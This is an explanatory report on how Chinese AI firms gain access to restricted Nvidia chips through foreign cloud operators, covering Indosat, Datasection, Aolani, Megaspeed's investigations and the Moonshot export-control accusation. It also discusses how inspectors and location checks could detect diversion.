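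Zankore has customers for the first 200 megawatts but has not named them in its announcements. Ooredoo's chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, told Hancock that demand exceeds supply and that the venture is "cherry-picking our tenants" for their finances and for "reputational compliance". He did not explain what would disqualify a tenant. An operator with more applicants than space can at least risk asking them awkward questions. That may have been harder for Indosat in 2024, when it was waiting for a first big customer before it would buy.

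Indosat also has a venture with the Indonesian company Arsari Group. Investortrust's *Indosat and Arsari Group Launch AI Digital Highway* reports that the venture will rent out GB300 chips and build a $22 million assembly line for AI chips in Indonesia.

After BIS issued its November 2026 rule, Nvidia stopped shipping AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report described in TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). A long stoppage could delay Zankore's first phase.

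### Who could have identified the tenant before shipment

A location check on the 2,304 chips would have shown them in or near Jakarta, where they were supposed to be. The people who could have named INF before the racks left the United States worked at Aivres and Indosat. INF signed the contract in its own name, without using a shell company or a reseller, and the exporter had introduced it to Indosat.

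Nvidia could have found out by asking, since it had working relationships with both companies. It could have required them to name any large tenant before it supplied the racks, though the law did not oblige it to.

BIS was in the worst position because it would normally learn about a buyer's customers from a licence application, and this sale did not require one. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks, points out that BIS rules already require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, and calls for stricter checks on intermediaries. But Aivres could reasonably have named Indosat as the end user here, because Indosat would keep and run the chips. Kendler told the Journal that by not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the government was "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence."

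Aivres would have learned nothing new from due diligence, because it had found the tenant itself. With a $100 million sale at stake, it had little reason to volunteer the tenant's name to BIS. If the rules had required the intended tenant to be named before export, BIS would have learned about INF while the racks were still in the United States. BIS could then have checked the answer against INF's contract with Indosat, which was signed before Indosat bought anything.

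## Tencent in Japan and Australia, ByteDance in Malaysia: clusters built for one customer

INF Tech's 2,304 chips make a small cluster by the standards of China's largest technology companies. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, have sought much bigger clusters through the same arrangement, in which a local company buys the chips mainly because one large customer wants to rent them. Tencent reportedly rents from Datasection, a Japanese company that describes the deal in detail in its stock exchange filings but never names the customer.

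### Datasection's contracts

Until recently Datasection mainly sold data analytics and marketing services. In July 2025 it agreed to buy 5,000 B200 chips for $272 million from Giga Computing, a Taiwanese server maker, and planned to install them in Osaka. Datasection's *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025) explains that a potential client, "one of the world's largest cloud service providers", had asked for them. The client signed a contract six days later. According to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025), it was worth $406 million over three years, and Datasection could extend it by two more.

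The client signed through an intermediary, NowNaw Japan, rather than directly with Datasection. NowNaw is a Tokyo company founded in October 2022 with capital of 10 million yen, about $69,000. It also develops the software Datasection uses to manage its clusters. In the year to March 2026, nearly all of Datasection's AI revenue came through NowNaw, according to W.Media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026).

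In October 2025 the same customer, again through NowNaw, ordered capacity in a Sydney data center for $800 million over three years. According to a December 2025 notice, also titled *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets*, Datasection then bought 10,000 B300 chips for the site from Inventec, another Taiwanese manufacturer, for $521 million. The customer had asked for the B300 instead of the B200. According to Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025), the contract rose to $891 million, with an added one-off fee of $74 million, partly for a cluster "dedicated exclusively to the Customer". The customer would therefore pay about $3.40 per chip per hour, and over three years Datasection would receive nearly twice what the chips cost, before power, rent and interest.

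### How Tencent's name came out

Datasection disclosed all of those figures but did not name Tencent. In December 2025 the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that one large customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for much of Datasection's stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips. Anyone could have calculated both totals from the filings by adding $406 million to $800 million and 5,000 chips to 10,000. The newspaper's unnamed sources identified the customer as Tencent.

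Barron's also named Tencent that month. Its source was one person who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan (Suresh, *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, 2026). Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, told Barron's, "I don't say yes; I don't say no." Tencent said its use of cloud services was "both transparent and legal" (MEXC, *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers*, 2025).

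Datasection's description of its customer would fit Amazon or Microsoft equally well, so the claim that the customer is Tencent depends on the unnamed sources. The claim is probably right, because two newspapers reported it and neither Datasection nor Tencent denied it when asked.

Ishihara said the contracts run through a partner to protect client data. The arrangement kept the customer's name from the public, but Datasection apparently knew it, since the company describes discussing prices, chip models and sites with the customer.

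### Which chips the customer was using

Datasection's filings contradict the claim in MEXC's article that a data center outside Osaka was already running thousands of Nvidia chips for Tencent in December 2025. Datasection (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had "successfully procured" all 625 servers for Osaka and that some had arrived. But its *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2026), from May 2026, says the company had acquired only 48 of them, with 384 chips, and meant to use those elsewhere. It still owed $252 million on the rest, which the seller would not ship without payment.

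By then Datasection had switched from Osaka to Inzai, a city near Tokyo, and ordered 5,080 B300 chips for $325 million. The customer had asked for the newer chips and for the move, which would reduce the delay between sending data and getting a response. A few milliseconds make no difference to a training run, so the customer probably also planned to run trained models there for users.

Datasection's *大口受注に関するお知らせ* (2025), a notice about a large order, discloses that the customer wanted computing capacity before the Japanese site was ready. From mid-September 2025, Datasection gave the customer capacity on an unnamed partner's servers. The monthly bill rose from $2.2 million in September to $25.8 million in October, and averaged $33.2 million in early 2026.

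| Contract | Chips | Price | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, later Inzai | 5,000 B200, changed to 5,080 B300 | $135 million a year, under renegotiation | Deliveries under way, full operation delayed |
| Partner's servers | Undisclosed | $33.2 million a month | Ended, backdated to 1 April |
| Sydney | 10,000 B300 | $297 million a year plus $74 million | Full operation delayed |

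Datasection has not disclosed how many chips the partner supplied. A B200 cost about $2,260 a month in the Osaka contract, so $33.2 million would rent nearly 15,000 chips at that price. If the partner's chips were of a similar class, the customer had about as much capacity as the newspapers described, but in a different place. W.Media reports that Datasection's software was operating 20,180 chips in Japan, Australia and Thailand in May 2026. Datasection's own sites cannot account for that number, because Datasection (2026) announced the start of B300 deliveries to Inzai only in July. The figure may include the partner's chips or describe planned capacity.

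The chain of contracts for the partner's servers was longer than the one for Osaka. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026) describes the partner as a leading overseas company. Datasection bought the capacity through Inno Japan, a company that NowNaw had set up, and sold it to the customer through NowNaw. Companies with the same representative director, Yuki Azuma, were therefore on both sides of Datasection in the chain. A regulator who asked the partner for the name on its contract might have learned only of a small company in Tokyo.

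In August 2026 Datasection withdrew from this arrangement, citing "various circumstances", and NowNaw agreed to pay it $35 million. The two companies based the fee on the profit Datasection would have made over the remaining 18 months and on the risks NowNaw bears toward the customer. This suggests the rental continued without Datasection. If so, the public will learn much less about it, because NowNaw is not listed and Datasection no longer has a reason to report on it.

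### Were the chips "for" Tencent?

If Tencent is the customer, Datasection's filings give a stronger basis for arguing that the chips were "for" a Chinese company, and so fell under the headquarters test, than anything reported about INF Tech. The customer asked for the first purchase, chose the chip models and had the Japanese site moved. Datasection expected the customer's advance payments to cover about 29% of the price of the Sydney chips.

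However, Datasection was to own the chips and pay for the rest with loans and new shares. Datasection, not the customer, holds the option to extend the contracts. Ishihara said that Datasection could cancel if the rules tightened, and that demand was high enough to replace a customer easily, perhaps after stopping operations for a week. As with Indosat, the arrangement therefore seems better read as lawful, though a regulator would have had good reason to ask questions before the chips shipped.

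Ishihara also said that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved the use of the chips. It is unclear what Commerce would have approved, since sending such chips to a Japanese company in Japan or Australia did not normally need a licence. Approval would be significant if officials knew who the tenant was, but his remark does not show whether they did.

A short seller, who profits if a share price falls, has questioned Datasection's ties to First Plus, a Singapore investment company owned by a Chinese national. Datasection is raising 50 billion yen from First Plus by issuing rights to buy new shares. According to MEXC's article, First Plus wants to stay below a one-third stake and has given up its voting rights. Even a controlling stake would not automatically make the headquarters test apply, because First Plus is based in Singapore.

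An Nvidia spokesperson defended such deals to Barron's, saying that the rules deliberately let approved companies set up and run clouds in unrestricted countries, and that winning those clouds' business was critical to American technological leadership and national security. The spokesperson described the rules accurately, but the leadership argument holds only if the clouds would otherwise buy from a foreign rival, and few could have done so in 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the AI chips Huawei produces in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's shipments.

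By November 2026 Nvidia had become stricter, reportedly requiring cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their use non-Chinese (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Counted alone, a cluster rented entirely to Tencent would fail that test. Datasection could also count a planned cluster of 4,696 B200 chips near Bangkok, which is for a US-based customer according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*, but those would be only 24% of the chips at its three planned sites. The Bangkok order also shows that dedicating a cluster to one customer is normal in this business, whatever the customer's nationality.

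### ByteDance's plan with Aolani

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a larger project in Malaysia, where ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems with some 36,000 chips. Aolani would buy them from Aivres, the server builder that supplied Indosat. Tanna and Christy (2026) wrote for Reuters that the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion "if the plan goes through", although the headline, *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, suggests that ByteDance already had the chips.

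Aolani told the Journal that it was operating with about $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the planned value. At the project's average price, that would buy about 20 systems, with 1,440 chips in total. ByteDance's share may be smaller, because the $100 million covers all of Aolani's hardware, and neither the chip models nor the users are public. It is also unclear how much Aolani has installed since March.

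Reports differ on the chip model. The Reuters text gives B200, but a subheading on one republished copy gives B300. Tom's Hardware identifies the systems as GB200 racks, the type Indosat bought, which use B200-generation chips. The chip count fits that description, since 500 racks of 72 chips make exactly 36,000, while 500 ordinary eight-chip servers would hold only 4,000. But Nvidia's newer GB300 racks also hold 72 chips. The price also leaves some doubt, because $2.5 billion comes to $5 million a rack, while Indosat had agreed to pay about $3.1 million for each of its GB200 racks. The difference could reflect newer chips, extra networking equipment or higher prices.

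Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani would own and operate the cluster. A sale to ByteDance itself would have fallen under the headquarters test. Nvidia told the Journal that it had no objection and repeated its defense of foreign clouds.

ByteDance wanted the chips for research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide. It runs more than a dozen AI apps and was also discussing capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder. A company with users around the world needs data centers outside China, so some of the demand for offshore chips would exist without export controls. The controls matter more for training, which ByteDance could otherwise do in China.

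### Training data in suitcases

Malaysia also provided the best-known example of a remote tenant carrying its data by hand instead of sending it over the network. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown there from Beijing with suitcases of hard drives holding about 80 terabytes of AI training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it home.

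A fast connection could have carried that much data in under a day, but at 100 megabits per second the transfer would have taken two and a half months. Flying the data made sense if the company had only a slow connection out of China. It may also have wanted to avoid the attention a large transfer might attract.

Once the training data is in the data center, the only large file left to move is the finished model, which is far smaller. A model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up, takes up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single drive. An official watching for heavy traffic between China and the data center could therefore miss the whole project. Running a model for users in China, however, creates continuing traffic because every question and answer has to travel over the network.

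### How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

No government keeps a register of tenants, so estimates of the total rely on reported deals and assumptions about the rest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published one in October 2026, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. According to ServerNews, IFP estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, out of 4.6 million available to China. The 4.6 million also includes Chinese-made chips, lawful imports and smuggled chips.

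Reported deals give a rough check on the estimate. Besides the INF, Datasection and Aolani deals, two large ones became public in autumn 2026. Oracle agreed to provide Tencent with about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia for $7 billion over five years, according to *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026). Nscale, a British cloud company, has about $3 billion of contracts with Chinese customers including ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). One of these contracts gives Tencent access to 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia.

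| Tenant | Operator | Place | Chips agreed or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat | Jakarta | 2,304 |
| Tencent (reported) | Datasection | Inzai and Sydney | 15,080 |
| ByteDance | Aolani | Malaysia | about 36,000 |
| Tencent | Oracle | Southeast Asia | about 100,000 |
| Tencent | Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 |

These five deals cover about 159,000 chips. A Blackwell chip has roughly two and a half times the total processing performance of an H100, so the four deals other than Oracle's come to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The reports do not name the model of Oracle's chips, which could add anywhere from 100,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. Oracle's contract works out at about $1.60 per chip per hour, half of Datasection's price, which could mean older chips or a bulk discount.

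The five deals together provide 250,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, well under half of IFP's figure, and much of that capacity was not yet running in 2026. Either most offshore rental has gone unreported or IFP's estimate is too high. Unreported rental is at least plausible, because Datasection's customer used the partner's servers for months before the company disclosed it, and Alibaba, one of the largest tenants, does not appear in the table. Still, the evidence fits a total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents about as well as it fits a million.

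Chinese companies can also rent from data centers inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment thinks this probably happens but has found much less information about it. It suspects Chinese companies prefer third countries because US authorities can collect intelligence more easily at home.

IFP expected remote access to grow to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, while China's total rose to 8.8 million. Rental would provide more than two fifths of the increase in the total. IFP wants tighter limits on foreign cloud access, so it has some incentive to forecast a large number, and it made the forecast before BIS issued its November 2026 rule. Chinese AI companies anticipated the risk of such limits, and a week before the rule took effect, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that they were hurrying to reserve chips abroad.

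## Megaspeed: when the operator itself is under suspicion

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. Authorities in Singapore, Malaysia and the United States are investigating whether some of those chips went elsewhere, whereas nobody has accused Indosat or Datasection of hiding where their chips are. Journalists have separately reported that Megaspeed rented chips in the Malaysian and Indonesian data centers to Chinese companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no authority has announced charges against it.

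### Who owns the company

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, traces its ownership through public records. In March 2023 the company took its current name, and all its shares went to Huang Le Limited in the British Virgin Islands. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident. By November 2023 the records no longer listed her as a director, and the shares had passed to an entity owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman.

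She seems to have kept more control than those records suggest. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), she was chief executive, chair and one of the people who controlled the company when Singapore's police investigated her. In May 2026 the short seller Culper Research quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying she was "actually still our boss", although Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. Tan has been hard to find. Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, went to the address of his company Monster Investment and found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the company.

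Under the headquarters test, sellers needed a licence for every advanced chip they sent Megaspeed if its ultimate parent was based in China or Hong Kong, even if no Chinese tenant used the chips. C4ADS (2026) traced a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, but ties alone would not meet the test.

### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed's total assets grew about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion, so it must have started the year with little more than $30 million. Nearly all of that growth presumably came from lenders, investors, suppliers who extended credit, or customers who paid in advance. If most of the money came from one Chinese customer, a regulator could argue that the chips were "for" that customer, as it could with Datasection's chips.

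In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products. Most came from Aivres, the server builder that also supplied Indosat. The reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday and found two employees.

Bloomberg published a larger figure in December 2025, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the investigation, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including 136,000 chips, nearly 60 times as many as in INF Tech's cluster. More than half came from the Blackwell line. C4ADS also gives the $4.6 billion figure but credits press reports, so it is not independent confirmation.

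### Two allegations about different chips

Singapore's police are investigating the first allegation. Companies under investigation, including Megaspeed, bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and police want to know whether anyone then sent them elsewhere, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. The ministry has not published the number of servers or where police think they went.

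The second allegation is about chips that stayed where they were supposed to be. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed leases capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites. The New York Times found that data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, and noted that this was not necessarily illegal.

| | Servers left Malaysia | Chips stayed and served Chinese tenants |
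|---|---|---|
| Main evidence made public | Gap between imports and the chips that visitors saw | Press reports of leases to Alibaba |
| Legal position before 19 November 2026 | Possible false declaration in Singapore; breach of US rules if the chips went to China without a licence | Generally lawful, unless Megaspeed had a Chinese parent or bought the chips for a Chinese company |
| Result of a location check | Late replies or none from chips in China | Pass |
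| Records that could settle it | Serial numbers, freight papers and customs records from several countries | Rental contracts, payments and user accounts |
| Status in early December 2026 | Under investigation, unproven | Reported, with no finding that it broke the law |

Both allegations against Megaspeed could be true, since some of its chips may have been smuggled to China while others were rented to Chinese companies abroad. But the same chip cannot be in Shenzhen and serving Alibaba from Malaysia at the same time, so each chip that an inspector finds working for a Chinese tenant at its declared location is one fewer that could have been smuggled to China.

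### What a location check could settle

A location check would be a good test of whether Megaspeed's chips are in China. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, could answer a landmark in Singapore, just across the water, within a few milliseconds. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A regulator with a list of the chips that Nvidia and the server builders sold could count how many of Megaspeed's chips replied in time. A chip that did not reply might be in China or in a crate in a Malaysian warehouse.

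The check is less well suited to Singapore's question of whether the declarations were true. Megaspeed also has data centers in Indonesia, and the Indonesian island of Batam is about as close to Singapore as Johor is. If a company declared a server for Malaysia and then moved it to Batam, the declaration might be false, though the move would probably not have broken US rules. The police could not tell the two places apart using a single landmark in Singapore. They would need more landmarks or Indonesian customs records.

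Adding more landmarks would not help with the second allegation, because a chip would send the same replies whether it was running jobs for Alibaba or for a Malaysian bank.

### What visitors have counted

The most specific public evidence of missing chips comes from Nvidia's visits to the data centers. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips there, according to inventory details shared with US officials. If more than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, the teams should have seen at least 68,000. Most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report, so slow installation does not easily explain the difference.

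The gap could have other innocent explanations. The teams may not have visited every site, and some servers may have been in storage. Adding Malaysian and Indonesian imports could also double-count servers that Megaspeed brought into Malaysia first and Indonesia later, unless Bloomberg corrected for that. The research group Epoch AI puts the gap at tens of thousands of chips but writes only that Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates" it. Nvidia repeatedly said it had found no evidence of diversion. The gap is large enough to justify a full count, but it does not show that the missing chips are in China.

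US officials made their own check, a post-shipment verification, on 24 June 2025. In these checks, BIS agents visit a buyer to confirm that it has received the goods and is using them as declared. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, the check was voluntary and Alice Huang was present. It appears to have taken place in Singapore, since police there interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. If so, the agents could examine papers and ask questions but could not count servers that were supposed to be in Malaysia. Neither government has published a result.

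In November 2026, Megaspeed said it had cooperated with US inspections and had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could do more than any earlier visit to explain the gap, but only if it starts from the sellers' records, because lawyers working from Megaspeed's own inventory would not look for chips missing from it.

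### The investigations

Singapore opened its investigation in February 2025, and the ministry says no other country had asked for it. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the suspected offences are false declarations and related crimes under its own law. A server could therefore reach China in breach of US rules without anyone committing an offence in Singapore, as long as every declaration made there was true.

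Police needed records from where the servers came from and where they ended up. They sought information about Super Micro, the US server maker, which gave only limited cooperation, according to the ministry. Singapore raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and repeated its request several times from September, but by November 2026 it had received little information or help.

In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They also found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role at Megaspeed. She received a stern warning, left Singapore the same month and may not return. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

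The Megaspeed investigation is easy to confuse with Singapore's case against four people and four companies because some coverage mentions them together. The authorities have not charged Megaspeed. The Singapore Police Force (2026) named the four charged companies as Luxuriate Your Life and three members of the Aperia Group. In that case, the minister K Shanmugam said in March 2025 that officials did not know whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination (Fortune, 2025). Twenty months later, the ministry still did not answer the same question in its account of the Megaspeed investigation.

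The American investigation began earlier. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that Commerce started looking into Megaspeed in 2024, after monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. After the June check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for any criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Their statement came four days after Singapore's complaint about American help and did not address the complaint.

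Few people outside the investigation knew how far it had gone. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton's office wrote to Commerce asking it to investigate Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership". Commerce had opened its inquiry more than nine months earlier.

Bloomberg's customs records show another batch of Blackwell chips arriving about five months after Nvidia's "no sell" listing, and about a month before Bloomberg's December 2025 report. The batch may have come from a server builder that already had the chips, such as Aivres, which had sold Megaspeed much of its hardware.

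Malaysia is also checking whether the chips that Megaspeed's local unit imported were later shipped elsewhere (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026). As of 1 December, no charges or court filings against Megaspeed were public (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026).

Megaspeed told the Associated Press that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and that media claims about its operations lack verifiable evidence. It did not answer specific allegations. It had said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers, and it has since hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

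### How an operator could mislead an inspector

An inspector usually depends on the operator for access to the building, a list of the servers and an explanation of who uses them. This works reasonably well if the operator is honest, but not if it is part of the scheme, because the inspector is then relying on a suspect for evidence.

The simplest way to deceive inspectors is to show them the chips and then move them. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes companies removing the accelerators from servers after an inspection. It also mentions an accusation that the Chinese developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips on. An operator with several sites could show the same servers twice if inspectors visit the sites on different days. Nobody has publicly shown that Megaspeed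 did any of this.

Inspectors can make such tricks harder by recording serial numbers, visiting all the sites at once and returning without notice. They can also check electricity use, because the power company reads the meter. At the roughly 1.7 kilowatts per chip that a GB200 rack draws, 68,000 Blackwells running hard would need about 110 megawatts, while 5,000 would need less than 10. An operator billed for only 10 megawatts could not easily claim to be running all 68,000, though it could still say that most of them were switched off.

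A location check reduces the need to trust the operator. A dishonest operator can stop a chip from replying, but it cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor unless it steals the chip's key.

No comparable protection exists against lies about tenants. An operator could show the inspector a genuine contract with a Singapore reseller and leave out that the reseller's only client is in Shanghai. It could also keep a second set of accounts. Walking through the server hall would not help, because the racks look the same whoever is using them. The inspector would need evidence from outside the company, such as bank transfers, the reseller's contracts or testimony from former employees. Much of that evidence is in other countries, and Singapore's experience with Super Micro suggests it can be slow to arrive.

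C4ADS recommends "meaningful post-sale end-user verification". For an operator like the one Megaspeed's accusers describe, this would have to include both counting the chips and examining customers' payments. A government that only counted the chips could clear an operator of smuggling and still learn nothing about its customers.

### Nvidia's chief executive and the blacklisting

In November 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials believed Alice Huang was a Chinese spy, possibly recruited to influence Nvidia to make its advanced chips more available to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned on 12 November after admitting an affair with her. That day, US Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy. Beijing rejects the allegation, and Singapore never investigated her for espionage.

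Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. Nvidia said the board had received input from senior US officials and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating reports that he was the target of a foreign intelligence effort. The board has also formed a committee to oversee export controls, and Nvidia is looking for a chief compliance officer.

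The relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed's head affects how much weight to give Nvidia's assurances, whether or not the spying allegation is true. Nvidia's teams made the best-known visits to Megaspeed's data centers, and Nvidia said publicly that it had found no diversion. There is no evidence that its chief executive influenced the visits or the statements. Even so, Nvidia is a poor substitute for an independent inspector, because it has a commercial interest in Megaspeed and its chief executive is personally close to Megaspeed's head.

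An unnamed Commerce official alleged that Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff about the case in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the agency. The staff declined a meeting, and by the same account Kessler told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce says it handled the case that way.

Hours after Nvidia announced the reinstatement, BIS moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). It also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion and did not say that any diversion had occurred. The next day Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country's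 investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Alibaba is Megaspeed's best-known reported tenant, but BIS listed Apex for diversion, not renting. BIS had addressed renting separately, in the rule that took effect four days earlier.

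The listing makes it much harder for Megaspeed to buy more chips, but it does not take away those already in its data centers or require the company to reveal who uses them. Megaspeed can ask BIS to remove it from the list, which gives the company a reason to share its census results. BIS could also ask for the customer contracts.

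## Moonshot and Thailand: a leading model and a disputed accusation

Company filings, customs records and journalists' sources revealed the Indosat, Datasection and Megaspeed deals. The case of Moonshot, an AI developer in Beijing, became public in July 2026, when White House science director Michael Kratsios accused the company of breaking US export rules by acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and by using such chips in Thailand. An unlicensed purchase would clearly have broken the rules, but using the chips in Thailand may not have. Unnamed sources have since said that Moonshot used chips of this generation, but not that it bought any.

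### The model and the accusation

Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest model that anyone could download, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang joins X, defends Chinese AI*. An index of chip companies' shares fell 12.5% in a week.

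Kratsios posted his accusation on X on 22 July. Besides making claims about chips, he alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was mainly answering a different question from Kratsios, although Stan presented him as disagreeing. In coverage published the same day, Huang argued against restricting Chinese models. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports that he rejected the "misconception" that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a backdoor, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (2026) reports that he called models like Kimi "excellent". Neither remark contradicts the claim about chips.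 Huang also has a commercial interest, since he expects free models to increase demand for Nvidia's products.

Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that by early December Huang had admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips ended up in China. His defense was that Nvidia did not know. The admission makes it easier to believe that a Chinese developer could have bought restricted servers, but it is not evidence that Moonshot did.

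### Which part alleged a breach

The words Stan quotes from the post do not show where the acquired servers were. If they went to China, someone smuggled them. If Moonshot or one of its subsidiaries bought them and kept them in Thailand, the seller needed a licence under the headquarters test. Either purchase would have involved a breach if there was no licence, but a location check would have exposed only the smuggling.

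Renting from an independent Thai operator was generally lawful, but a regulator might still have argued that the arrangement was unlawful because the exporter knew from the start that the chips were "for" Moonshot, as it might with Datasection's chips. Moonshot would also have broken the EAR by using the chips if it knew they had reached Thailand illegally. The quoted part of the post does not make either allegation.

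Commerce did not coordinate the post with Kratsios, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). That may be why the post conflated two kinds of conduct that BIS had long treated differently.

### What other sources have confirmed

Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, the GB300's product line. The Next Web reported that another person, described as familiar with Moonshot, confirmed that the company has a channel for using Blackwells through Southeast Asia. That person did not say whether Moonshot rents or buys the chips, and the legality depends on which it does.

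| Part of the accusation | Legal position in July 2026 | What other sources have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot acquired GB300 servers | A breach unless the seller had a licence | Nothing specific |
| Moonshot accessed GB300 chips in Thailand | Generally lawful | A Blackwell channel in Southeast Asia, on unspecified terms |
| Moonshot likely trained models on them | Not a breach in itself | Blackwells helped train K3, but their location is unclear |

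The sources contain much stronger evidence that Moonshot had Blackwells than that it bought GB300s. Some coverage blurred this distinction. The headline of *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes Moonshot as circumventing both US export controls and Chinese import controls, while the article's summary attributes the claim of a purchase to the US government.

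Anyone can download K3's weights, but examining them can't settle the matter because they contain no record of which chips produced them or where those chips were.

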